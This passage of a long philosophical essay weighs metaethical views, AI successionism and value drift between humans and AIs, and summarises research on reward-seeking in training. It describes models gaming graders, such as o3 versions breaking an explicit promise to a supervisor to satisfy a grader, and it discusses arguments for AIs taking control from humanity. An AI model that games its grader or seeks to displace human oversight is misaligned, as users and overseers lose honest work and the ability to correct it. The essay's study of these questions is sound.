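In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), the relativist Gilbert Harman imagined beings from outer space who land on Earth with no concern for human life, a case very close to that of successor minds. He thought it would be odd to say that they ought not to hurt us, because our suffering gives them no reason to stop. But he thought we would still judge them to be dreadful enemies and try to drive them off. Harman therefore gave up only the kind of criticism that appeals to reasons the aliens already have.

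A cruder relativist says that since the aliens' way of life is right for them, we would be wrong to interfere. Bernard Williams pointed out in *Morality* (1972) that this position contradicts itself. The relativist first claims that "right" and "wrong" only ever mean right or wrong for some group, then concludes with a rule against interference that is supposed to bind everyone. A relativist may well be tolerant, but only if her own standards recommend tolerance, and few people's standards recommend tolerating an invader.

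Ayer's version of expressivism makes condemning the paperclip galaxy sound rather like booing it. Simon Blackburn tried to show that an expressivist can say much more, a project he called quasi-realism in *Spreading the Word* (1984). He held that adding "it is true that" to a moral claim mostly repeats the claim, so anyone prepared to condemn cruelty may also say it's true that cruelty is wrong.

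Blackburn treats claims that morality is independent of our attitudes in the same way. He takes "Kicking dogs would be wrong even if we all approved of it" to express a further moral attitude, though it sounds like realist metaphysics. We object to kicking dogs because it hurts them, and we disapprove of anyone who would let its wrongness depend on how people feel about it. An expressivist can therefore say that a paperclip galaxy would be terrible even if every mind in it were delighted. Yudkowsky reaches the same verdict, but the expressivist doesn't need his theory of a fixed computation.

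In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard explains judgments about what to do as plans. People can plan for situations they will never face. A historian can decide what to do if she is Caesar at the Rubicon, with his troops, his information and even his ambitions. She can also decide what to do if she is a machine that controls a galaxy and wants paperclips. She may plan to leave the galaxy alone, while the machine plans to start turning its iron into paperclips. Since both plans are for the same situation and can't both be carried out, Gibbard can say that the historian and the machine disagree. Simple subjectivists can't say that, because they think each party is only reporting its own attitude.

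J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) defends error theory, the view that ordinary moral claims are all false. An error theorist must deny that the paperclip galaxy is morally worse than a happy one. She must also deny that it is morally just as good, and that building it is morally permissible, if these phrases are meant to describe objective facts. But Mackie did not think that people had to abandon their practical commitments, and he spent much of the book working out how they should live together. An error theorist can consistently be willing to die to prevent the paperclip galaxy, as long as she explains this by what she wants and whom she loves.

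On all these views, a person can hate a future and fight it, but they differ over whether she can accuse the minds who bring it about of a mistake. That accusation may help persuade a human opponent, but the orthogonality thesis suggests it would make little difference to a paperclip maximiser.

### Is it only partiality?

A more careful critic accepts all of this but replies that preferring our own values is still favouritism. If there is no truth about value, someone who prefers our values to a machine's is like a football supporter who wants her own town to win. No one can refute her, but she shouldn't expect her preference to persuade anyone else.

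Hanson comes close to this criticism in his conversation with Katja Grace, which Lantz paraphrases. People differ along many dimensions and strongly favour their own side on some of them. Hanson thinks "human or AI" is one of these. Only some of this partiality makes evolutionary sense. A person might want to stop anyone from leaving Earth, for fear that the settlers will get rich and outnumber those who stay. But the settlers would carry some of her genes with them, so that fear makes little evolutionary sense. Hanson thinks the same applies to spreading into new kinds of mind. In his view, for example, a *Star Trek* fan has nothing to fear from AIs, since some of them will prefer *Star Trek* to *Star Wars*.

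Grace objected that, by Hanson's own account, distant descendants might change so much that they no longer cared about Plato or Aristotle. Hanson answered that AIs will inherit our quarrels, including the one between those two, and feel them as vividly as we do. If he is right, the fan has less to worry about. But his answer is a prediction about AIs, and it doesn't show that she would be wrong to worry if the prediction turned out to be false.

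The comparison with football also treats impersonal values as if they were self-regarding. Soares (2023), in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, illustrates the difference with ice cream. He likes vanilla and doesn't mind whether AIs do, but he also wants everyone to have ice cream they enjoy, and alien minds to get whatever satisfies them. Soares argues that this wish for a universe that is good for everyone comes from us, and that other minds need not share it. We may hope that an ant queen gets what she wants, for example, but she will not care about us in return.

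A woman who prefers a joyful galaxy to a galaxy of paperclips isn't necessarily favouring her own side, since the reason she would give is the joy. A critic can rightly say that she is still relying on her own opinion of what matters, but he relies on his when he says that she should be impartial. Impartiality is also a value, so it needs a defence if hers does. One of Soares's readers, who called himself a human-centric carbon chauvinist, asked why his selfish desires should count for less than his broad, inclusive ones. If there are no objective values, nothing guarantees that the broader desires are better.

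Other people openly favour their own side. In *Why I am not a successionist*, Panickssery (2025) writes that she would not sterilise or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and that she feels the same about humanity. She prefers her own kind and thinks biology has hardwired the preference in her. She doesn't claim that only biological humans have moral value, a claim she thinks would be hard to justify.

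One reader thought Panickssery's phrase "hard to justify" showed a lingering belief in moral realism. She had considered the prospect of replacement and rejected it, and the reader asked what else there could be to do. Panickssery replied that it would be odd to tell other people to prefer her family to theirs, but that people could agree that everyone may prefer their own. Another reader said he too had a hardwired preference, for hurting people who opposed him, and that he worked hard to suppress it. He is right that a preference being hardwired does not show whether we should act on it. But the two preferences differ because most people, when they think it over, are glad to love their families and ashamed to enjoy revenge.

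An anti-realist therefore doesn't have to show that her partiality is objectively justified, but she may have to defend it to herself and to the people she lives with. About ten years ago, in an argument about future digital minds, Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for siding with humans. The word is an insult because it likens that preference to a racist's preference for his own kind. The comparison is good if we make conscious AIs and then treat them cruelly, but much weaker if we only decline to make AIs that would replace us. A couple who decide not to have a fourth child, because they want to look after the three they have, don't wrong anybody.

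### Three futures and five standards

If neither objective moral truths nor a duty of impartiality settles how we should judge a future, we have to judge it by what it contains. Suppose humans die out peacefully a few centuries from now, and one of three things follows.

In one future, an AI that plans brilliantly but has no inner life fills the galaxies with copies of some simple product. In another, the galaxies are full of minds that all have the same intensely pleasant experience for ever, with no friends, memories or plans. In a third, conscious AIs of many kinds live in many societies, and most of them are glad to be alive. They explore, argue and make things that we might or might not recognise as art.

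People judge such futures by different standards. They may ask how the lives feel from inside, whether the inhabitants get what they want, or whether the future contains particular things that humans care about, such as friendship, love, humour and music. They may also ask whether the universe is complex and full of new things, or whether the inhabitants are in some sense our family.

| Standard | Unconscious maximiser | Uniform bliss | Varied and curious AIs |
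|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Worthless, since nobody feels anything | Superb | Good |
| Satisfied preferences | Superb if any goal counts, worthless if only conscious wishes do | Good, if the minds want only what they have | Good, though some wishes conflict |
| Human goods | Worthless | Poor: pleasure, but no love, friendship or achievement | Fair or good, depending on how far their lives resemble ours |
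| Complexity or novelty | Poor, apart from the machinery | Very poor | Superb |
| Kinship | Poor | Poor, unless the minds began as human beings | Disputed |

The curious AIs do well by most standards, and nearly everybody would choose them over the maximiser. Yudkowsky is gloomy about AI and other people are cheerful often because they are picturing different columns. Barnett, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, suspects that many people expect almost no value from AIs with goals of their own because they imagine the paperclip maximiser, and he cites a Twitter poll he ran on the question. He sees no clear reason to think that such AIs are less likely to be conscious than obedient ones. He is right that the stereotype strongly influences people's judgments. Whether it is accurate depends on what engineers will build, which no theory of value can settle.

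Each standard also has its own problems. Experience is the hardest to check. Grace told Hanson that she would not like a world where nothing happened except that a number in a ledger got bigger, and that she wanted someone to be there enjoying it. But an AI that enjoys its life might behave the same way as one that only computes a score, so an observer might never be able to establish what the last column of the table depends on.

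Someone who counts only experience must also accept that a being with richer experience would matter more than we do. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel considers what follows if human lives matter more than animal lives because our pleasures and pains are richer. A machine capable of vastly more pleasure than we are would then matter vastly more than we do. The same could happen if we base our importance on our ability to reason, since something else could reason better.

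Without limits, the standard of satisfied preferences gives absurd results. A maximiser that wants paperclips and gets a galaxy of them has satisfied its preference perfectly. Even if we count only conscious minds, an engineer could easily meet the standard by making minds that want whatever they are going to get. And satisfying some preferences seems to make things worse. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are even the right target for AI, since some humans are sadists and sociopaths.

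Complexity is hard to define. One precise measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a thing. A page of random digits scores higher than a page of *Hamlet*, because a program can use the patterns in *Hamlet* to shorten it but has to store the random page in full. If value were complexity in this sense, the best possible universe would be full of random noise. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, a post against replacing humanity, sensibly concluded that anyone whose mathematics implies that we should want a uniform gas cloud or a giant random matrix should be extremely suspicious of that mathematics. The same commenter would still be happy for a more wonderful forest to replace some poorer ones. People who want complexity usually want the kind that somebody would find interesting, so their view again depends on experience or human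 goods.

The table leaves out how each future comes about. If the curious AIs had killed everyone to make room for themselves, most people would be far less pleased with them, and many would say that nothing good that came later could make up for the killing.

### Arguments for welcoming AI successors

*"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel's definition of AI successionists as people who believe that AI is our rightful heir and that we should hand over the world to it, even if humanity goes extinct as a result. Successionists hold this view for quite different reasons.

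The roboticist Hans Moravec and Panickssery both judge by kinship, but they disagree about whether making a mind is enough to make it family. Moravec wrote that he was less alarmed than many people by the prospect of machines replacing us, because he saw them as our progeny, or "mind children", and as "ourselves in more potent form". He would put "good" in the table's disputed cell, while Panickssery would put "poor". She accepts very gradual change in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, as when our ancestors evolved from apes. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over. The llamas owe their existence to the chimps but are not their children.

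Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, also compares AIs to children. He says we guide and teach children and don't treat them as machines to control. His argument is partly about fairness to the AIs. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, summarised Sutton and Hanson's outlook in a comment on Soares's post. In their view, we would rather the future went the way humans want, but we shouldn't make enormous sacrifices or keep AIs as slaves for ever to ensure that it does. We wouldn't want to be treated that way if our positions were reversed, and we have benefited from our ancestors letting values change.

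This is a good argument against enslaving conscious AIs, but it doesn't explain why we should build the ones that will want to replace us. In 2018, Christiano had raised a difficulty with comparing AIs to children, in a post on when an AI that doesn't share our goals would still be morally valuable. People who think of AIs as children imagine them spreading through space and making strange art. He wrote that it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to the corporations we create, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and doing its strange equivalent of maximising profit.

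Daniel Faggella puts most weight on experience and novelty. By a worthy successor he means a mind so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He has written that such a mind would stand above humans as humans stand above rodents. Shapiro, who once held similar views and now rejects them, takes Faggella's word "potentia" to mean something like the spark of life that we have a duty to pass on before stepping aside (*AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, 2026). The astronomer Martin Rees seems to ask for less. His interview is titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside" (The Trajectory, *Martin Rees*).

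Consciousness alone is a weak qualification for power, since tyrants are conscious too. Christiano distinguishes between an AI whose welfare matters and an AI whose choices we should be happy with, and worries that compassionate people will confuse them. If a conscious AI can suffer, we should not hurt it. Whether we should give it the galaxies depends on what it would do with them. In a discussion with readers, he added that an AI's preferences will usually matter much more than its own experiences, because its preferences determine what happens everywhere else. He thinks the danger grows once companies can design AIs to seem sympathetic. People who doubted that an automated PepsiCo deserved the universe might then look like moral monsters.

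Christiano is nevertheless open to some successors. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an AI that shares our goals and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If we score extinction as 0 and success as 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor has to score more than 90. One of his readers noted that extinction might deserve more than 0, because valuable alien civilisations could later use the space we left empty. If that possibility is worth 20, the gamble is worth 92, and an unconscious maximiser that took the aliens' space would be worse than our extinction.

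His argument for accepting some successors begins with the golden rule. He would hesitate to wrong the people of Alpha Centauri for the same reasons he would hesitate to wrong people in another country. If it proves very hard to build an AI that shares our goals, a good cosmic citizen might prefer handing control to a decent alien mind over running a serious risk of ending up with nothing.

He then describes a scheme that he cheerfully calls insane. We simulate the evolution of life until a civilisation appears, then test whether it is "nice", meaning that it would hand over to another nice simulated civilisation rather than risk extinction. If it passes, we show its members the real world and hand them control of it. If every nice civilisation in the universe did this, they would in effect swap places, and none would have to take the 10 per cent risk. Civilisations that refused to take part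 would get nothing from it. If only one simulated civilisation in ten passed the test, finding one would take ten times the resources.

Christiano doesn't recommend the scheme. He would much rather build an AI that shares our goals, because we could then take our time and still choose a successor later. He guessed that the value of AIs flourishing on their own terms might make up for about a quarter of what we would lose by failing to build one, but said that further thought could change that figure to zero or to more than 90 per cent. That range is so wide that it leaves an important question largely unanswered.

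Soares would welcome some non-human futures, though he is often taken to oppose them all. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, he hopes for friends with minds of silicon and for children whose goals would make him boggle. He fears a "valueless wasteland". His later post compares an empty art gallery with one where somebody is enjoying the pictures, and he would be thrilled by AIs that could be that somebody. So he would welcome the curious AIs in the last column. He disagrees with Sutton mainly because he expects the outcome in the first column unless people work out how to prevent it.

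Other writers would fill in the kinship row differently. Torres says that many people who reject AI successors still want posthumans to take over from our species, provided that these are transformed versions of themselves, with uploaded minds or bodies merged with machines. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres 2025) gives the investor Peter Thiel as an example. When an interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying yes, then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres wants our biological species to survive, and sees replacement by such posthumans as another way of losing it.

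### Why the idea is spreading

In October 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace us, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called it terrifying.

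A milder idea, with more supporters, is that humans should survive but let a benevolent AI make the most important decisions. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who casually told her that he could see no other way for things to go once superintelligence arrived. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that even the hopeful versions leave people little room to govern themselves. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, gives an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had rejected the idea a week earlier, but Williams was not persuaded.

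In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) attributes the spread of such views to the discomfort of people who build AI. They know the arguments that it could be disastrous, yet they are speeding it up and want to think well of themselves. They may also grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, and they have learned to associate technology with progress. On his account, an idea that removes all this discomfort at once will spread whether or not it is true. Successionism lets the builders believe that they are heroes on the right side of history and that the future will be good. Its supporters can also borrow the language of earlier moral campaigns to make defending humanity sound like prejudice.

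Kulveit acknowledges that this account explains why the idea spreads and doesn't show that it is false, though he thinks it is both false and dangerous. The account would be unfair as a refutation, because people who dread losing their jobs and their importance to AI have their own motive to believe that AIs could never matter.

Even if there are no moral truths for a person to get wrong out of self-interest, she can still ask whether she would keep an attitude once she knew how she came to hold it. An engineer who notices that he began calling AIs his children a month after he joined an AI company might reasonably reconsider, though he might find that he still feels the same way.

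In an appendix, Kulveit also objects directly that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then behave as if they had shown that the kind we are likely to get is good. He also warns against mistaking persuasiveness for wisdom. Some users of an older chatbot, ChatGPT 4o, became so attached to its personas that they gave them resources and campaigned for their rights, yet hardly anybody would want it to run the future. His last objection is that most people want their children to inherit the world, so a replacement would probably require force or trickery. This applies even to the curious AIs, because a person could admire everything about their civilisation and still think that nobody had the right to impose it.

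### The same metaethics, opposite verdicts

Two people can agree that there are no moral truths, agree on every fact about the three futures, and still rank them differently. Suppose Dora and Emil care only about experience and novelty, and score each out of ten. They both give uniform bliss 10 for experience and 0 for novelty, and both give the curious AIs 6 and 10. Dora puts 90 per cent of the weight on experience, so she gives bliss 9 overall and the curious AIs 6.4. Emil weights the two equally, so he gives bliss 5 and the curious AIs 8. Bliss ranks higher when experience gets more than about 71 per cent of the weight. Neither has made an error of fact or logic, and neither has to change their mind on learning that the other disagrees.

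Actual anti-realists differ by more than this. Soares, who refers readers to Yudkowsky's metaethics for the reasoning behind his view, thinks a universe of paperclips would be a catastrophe. One of Christiano's readers was just as sure that values are only ours, but drew almost the opposite conclusion. He would not want to die, but he thought paperclip maximisers were "not really that bad", because humanity would at least have left a permanent mark on the universe. He doubted that our own descendants in a million years would seem any less ridiculous to him than the maximisers. Another reader found this hard to comprehend, and asked why anyone would value a mark that nobody would ever see. No theory of what "good" means could have helped these two readers, who needed to discuss death, memory and the value of leaving a mark.

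Realists are no closer to agreement. Those who value only pleasure should want a future of uniform bliss, which appals the others. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that human beings collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. They consider an AI successor only as a way to pass on that value if a catastrophe is about to destroy us anyway. By contrast, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in a 2026 guest post for Forethought that leans towards realism, wants us to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. He thinks this would be much better than keeping humans in control or fixing our present values in place.

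Carlsmith, whose outlook is much less realist, also hopes for a wiser civilisation, but in his interview for The Trajectory he describes one in which AIs are tools that help people think more clearly. He and Bentham's Bulldog both value reflection highly, but they differ over who should do it. Their answers depend on how far each trusts people and machines, and on how much it matters that the people affected make the choice themselves.

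## Does the argument against AI values also condemn our human descendants?

Hanson argued that the case against AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would also condemn our own descendants, in a review he wrote the day the book was published in September 2025. People who would rather leave the future to humans than to machines usually assume that later humans will want roughly what we want, and Hanson thinks this assumption is unjustified.

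### Hanson's review

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, finds two main arguments in the book. The first is that you can't predict much about what a mind will want in new surroundings from how selection or training shaped it. It would have been very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream, sucralose (a sweetener without calories) or sex with contraception. Similarly, we can't predict what today's AIs will want once they are far more powerful. On this argument, most of the things they might want would be easier to achieve without us, so they will kill us. The second argument is that joy, and anything else that makes a mind valuable, is rare among possible minds, so training is unlikely to produce it and a future run by AIs would be worth little.

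Hanson objects that these arguments "prove way too much", because selection and something like training will also change our human descendants. We can't predict in detail what people will want in 2300, and they will probably be far more powerful than anyone who still lives as we do. The same reasoning would imply that they will be joyless and will kill whoever is weaker, so we should prevent any powerful group from ever changing. He adds that if nobody in the future will be happy anyway, it is hard to see why we should care who wins.

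Hanson (2012) had made a similar argument about an earlier paper, *Intelligence Explosion*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who feared machines that could outdo us at everything and would have no need to trade with us. He quoted their passage with "descendants" in place of "machines" and said that the concern hardly changed. In his view, they were worried about the speed of change. Suppose that values shift by one step every 25 years. A woman who lives to 75 sees three steps, but if change becomes five times as fast, she sees fifteen and ends her life among powerful people whose values she may detest. Hanson called those who would prevent this by controlling everything that shapes values "value totalitarians", though he admitted that their solution deserved consideration.

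In his 2025 review, he thinks joy is probably common. He doubts that an AI's past training is no guide at all to what it will later want. He also doubts that all our influence on AIs must come early, since there might be a long period in which people see how AIs behave and reward them accordingly.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares claim

Hanson's paraphrase conveys the book's pessimism but applies it too broadly. In the passages he quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares call a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict" and suggest that the link between training and wants may be unpredictable even in principle. But they still predict, in broad terms, that those wants will be strange and bear little resemblance to anything nice. In *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, Mowshowitz answers Hanson's second doubt by saying that nobody had claimed we can infer nothing from training.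 He is right, although he also prints Hanson's paraphrase as if it were the book's own text.

Someone can predict that AIs will kill us without being able to predict what they will want, just as you can be confident that a leaf dropped from a tower won't land on a particular coin without knowing where it will land. One of Hanson's readers saw a contradiction in this. Hanson told another reader that if we could predict the broad features of an AI's values, we could make AIs with broad features we liked. That is true if we can predict how different kinds of training lead to different values, but knowing only that an AI's values won't match ours doesn't help us make them match.

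The book's forecast of a joyless future concerns AIs built with methods like today's. Yudkowsky and Soares think a machine could feel joy if its makers carefully gave it that ability. They also contrast an AI's psychology with what humans evolved and then developed through culture. So it is Hanson who extends the argument to human descendants. That is a fair way to test the argument, but it succeeds only if the premises are as true of people as of machines. A child starts with a human brain, which a century of cultural change leaves mostly unchanged. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares think culture matters little compared with DNA.

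Yudkowsky and Soares do hold the third claim, about early influence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes their passage on the gap between "before" and "after". They argue that engineers can test their ideas on an AI before it is strong enough to kill everyone, but that afterwards the ideas have to work on the first try.

### Engines and hearts

Either Yudkowsky or Soares replied under *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that fun and other valuable things will last if beings who love fun deliberately make more beings who love fun. The comment is unsigned in the circulating copy, but Hanson's answer refers to "your book". Most ways of banging iron together don't produce an engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin it. It doesn't follow that every change will, because a competent engineer can make a good one.

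This reply defends the book against the charge that it condemns all change, but it also supports much of Hanson's case. Nobody has been engineering human values, so if undirected changes wreck the engine, they should eventually wreck it in humans too. The reply offers no reason to think that our descendants will start directing those changes. Hanson asked whether well-informed changes were supposed to be easier to make in biological descendants than in AIs. That was the right question, because engineers can at least edit an AI directly.

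Another reader suggested replacing the engine with a heart. Hearts have changed for 500 million years without an engineer, and most are much better than the first ones because animals with bad hearts die. Selection is therefore different from random change, but it improves hearts because they help animals survive, and it would protect fun only to the extent that fun helps them survive too.

A calculation illustrates Hanson's point. Suppose that each generation loses 2 per cent of its parents' values and replaces them with values its parents would not have cared about. About half of the original values remain after 35 generations, and about 5 per cent after 150 generations, or nearly 4,000 years. An AI that shared only 5 per cent of our values would cause the same loss immediately, but the delay in the human case matters little to someone who cares about the next billion years.

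One commenter answered that human societies tend to change in directions that people would endorse on reflection, whereas a superintelligent AI's goals would have no such connection to our values, because an AI that knew it was in training could score well whatever it wanted. If he is right about half of the changes in human values, only 1 per cent of our values is lost to drift in each generation, but after 150 generations about 22 per cent would remain untouched. To do much better, people would have to notice unwelcome changes and reverse them. Hanson, who thinks arguments seldom change values, would also dispute the figure of one half.

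### Predicting what training will produce

Commenting on a repost of Hanson's review in January 2026, Falk Lieder argued that a biologist could have predicted tastes like the one for ice cream. An animal needs ways to detect that it has achieved something useful, such as finding energy-rich food. Because its brain has limited capacity, each detector checks only a few features, and only well enough for the environment in which it evolved. The detector will therefore also respond to later inventions, such as sucralose, that have those features without the benefit. Lieder thought that engineers could predict similar failures in AIs and prevent them, or keep the AIs away from situations in which they would occur, much as governments ban addictive drugs that imitate the brain's own signals.

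Erich Grunewald agreed about the simple cases but doubted that Lieder's method would have predicted the peacock's tail. He also listed poetry, chess, comedy, monasticism and philosophy, which are important to human life but have no obvious connection to any such detector. Someone using the method might know that an AI's training would go wrong somewhere without knowing where. Grunewald has the stronger argument if the question is what a very powerful mind will do with its freedom, since people took up philosophy and comedy when they had time to spare. Lieder's suggestion is more useful for AIs that are still doing roughly the work people trained them to do.

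Barnett and his co-authors, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, reject the comparison with evolution altogether. Natural selection can act on a brain only through the genome, which contains very little of what the brain will hold and nothing the animal learns. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AIs, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think it is more like a child's learning. A child raised in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

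The mechanisms do differ, which weakens the argument from ice cream. But the example of the child assumes a human learner. A parrot raised in the same household might learn to say that usury is wicked without objecting to usury. Barnett and colleagues also point out that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail, cheating and antisemitism, is thoroughly human. That counts against the word "alien", but it is not very reassuring.

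The philosopher Maarten Boudry, whom Vasco Grilo quoted in the same discussion, compares AI to dogs. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce and have bred out most of their aggression. Humans still decide which AIs to develop and release, so Boudry regards AIs as domesticated and expects selection to favour friendly ones. One of Hanson's readers had already questioned this kind of comparison, arguing that we think of dogs because they are among the few animals suited to domestication, and that people have never managed to domesticate zebras.

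### Evidence from recent training

Researchers can now test some of this on real models. Much recent training uses reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The developers want the model to aim to do the task well, but it might learn to aim for high scores instead. The two motives are hard to tell apart because they produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

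In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated what the grader rewards from what OpenAI's leadership prefers by changing what models believed about each. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented memos, articles and other documents that described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that prefers honesty. They trained the other copy on documents that described the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

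| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had become far more sensitive to the grader's perceived preferences, and it sometimes broke the promise even when its written reasoning mentioned the conflict. The researchers found the same trend on average across 14 coding tests involving disagreements about trivial matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

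The researchers had to set the grader's preferences against somebody else's, because a helpful model that learns only that graders like double quotation marks may infer that users like them too, and adopt them for the users' sake. To check their method, they trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. They also found that training a model to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

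The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that the public used. The trend may also not hold for other models. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* by vigji reported that the effect did not appear when the experiment was repeated on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The amount or kind of training may explain the difference, but one failed replication on another model isn't enough to tell which.

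Other researchers are trying to explain why training spreads traits nobody asked for. Biologists use the Price equation to describe how selection changes a trait. If offspring inherit the trait faithfully, the trait's average changes by Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*, where *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of offspring, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and the covariance Cov(*w*, *z*) measures how much *w* and *z* vary together. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning.

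Suppose that half of a model's answers are long, and that long answers happen to be more accurate. The grader rewards only accuracy, but a round of training multiplies the frequency of long answers by 1.2 and that of short answers by 0.8. The covariance between length and the multiplier is 0.1 and the average multiplier is 1, so the share of long answers rises from 50 to 60 per cent. *Trait Hitchhiking* demonstrates this effect in a tiny artificial model. A trait that played no part in the reward became more common when it was associated with good performance and rarer when it was associated with bad performance. It could not spread if none of the model's possible actions displayed it.

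Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a broader mathematical framework for measuring such pressures and tests it on several models. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes a model more likely to end up pursuing reward, even if it rarely reasoned about reward at first. Højmark and colleagues give a plausible reason: following the grader's preferences scores well in many settings.

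These findings fit "predictable but unwelcome" better than "unpredictable". The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described the danger of models that care about their reward in 2022, and the late version of o3 behaved much as her description would suggest. But the evidence concerns models under supervision. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, and their measurements do not distinguish the two. They also point out that this approval is undefined where there is no grader. The experiments therefore favour neither Hanson's nor Yudkowsky's view of what a far more powerful AI would do once nobody could supervise it.

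### Is it prejudice to fear AIs more?

Hanson has a harsher explanation of why people fear AIs more than their own descendants. He says they "other" the AIs, meaning that they see them as strangers to fear and control, and that "hate" and "intolerance" are not too strong for this attitude. As Carlsmith reconstructs the charge in his 2024 series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, people think AIs are more likely than future humans to murder, overthrow governments and ignore property rights, and more likely to create a future with almost no value. Hanson holds that AIs are no more likely to do any of this, and that the additional fear must therefore be arbitrary favouritism toward our own group.

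Carlsmith first clarifies that people like Yudkowsky generally care whether AIs suffer and don't mind that AIs run on silicon. Fearing someone for being different is also not always a vice. If Bob differs from you in that he likes to murder people, you have good reason to keep him away from your children. Any ethics has to draw lines somewhere, at least to explain why owning a laptop is permissible and owning a slave is not.

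Hanson expects AIs to resemble us because people will design them for roles that humans now fill and the law will restrain them as it restrains us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson gives too little argument for this. An AI could fit into the human economy without having human values, just as a colleague can be charming but care only about promotion. And laws that protect humans may stop working once AIs have most of the power to enforce them.

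Carlsmith is more troubled by Hanson's claim about humans. Carlsmith replies that if human values would drift until they were as foreign to us as a paperclip maximiser's, even without AI, then someone who cares about the future would have a reason to exert more control over human values, not a reason to worry less about AI. Hanson's argument can show that people have been inconsistent, but they could become consistent by worrying about both AI and human value drift.

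Hanson suggests that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make later people more Greek. Carlsmith answers that nearly everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values, and that minds who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad of theirs. He asks instead whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that later people became less Greek. If Aristotle would have come to see that slavery is wrong, he would have been mistaken by his own standards to preserve it. But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. If the Greeks would be horrified by us even after reflection, their example suggests that we too would be horrified by our descendants, and it gives us no reason to welcome that.

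The kind of control people have in mind also matters. Hanson compares some of it to brainwashing and lobotomy. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling toward a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Someone who diverts the boulder to a button that will create Bill, who follows moral rules, has not brainwashed Sally. A reader of Hanson's 2012 comment similarly argued that whoever builds an AI chooses some values for it, friendly or not. But Carlsmith adds that present training doesn't create a mind from scratch, so it raises a more serious worry about brainwashing than the boulder case does.

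He grows more uncomfortable when he considers another of Yudkowsky's premises, that value is fragile: if a powerful mind pursued something slightly different from what we value, almost nothing we care about would be left. Humans' values also differ, and might still differ after long reflection. Someone who distrusts an AI because its values would be slightly wrong should therefore distrust a neighbour with the same power. One reader of Barnett and colleagues wrote that a single human who became superintelligent would also bring a high risk of disaster, probably through selfishness.

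Yudkowsky's hope that human values largely overlap reduces the problem, but under the fragility premise we should fear even small differences. Anyone who accepts the premise and still trusts humans with the future must be relying either on very close agreement or on nobody gaining enough power to control it. The second is a reason to prevent any single mind, human or artificial, from taking over.

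### Has any generation chosen its future?

Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, argues that there is a fairly strong sense in which humanity has never controlled its future, though people often describe the danger of AI as losing that control. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace hunting and gathering, that states would grow, or that slavery and disease would spread. He argues that no generation really gets to choose what comes later as long as competition is strong or societies drift at random, though a few groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence.

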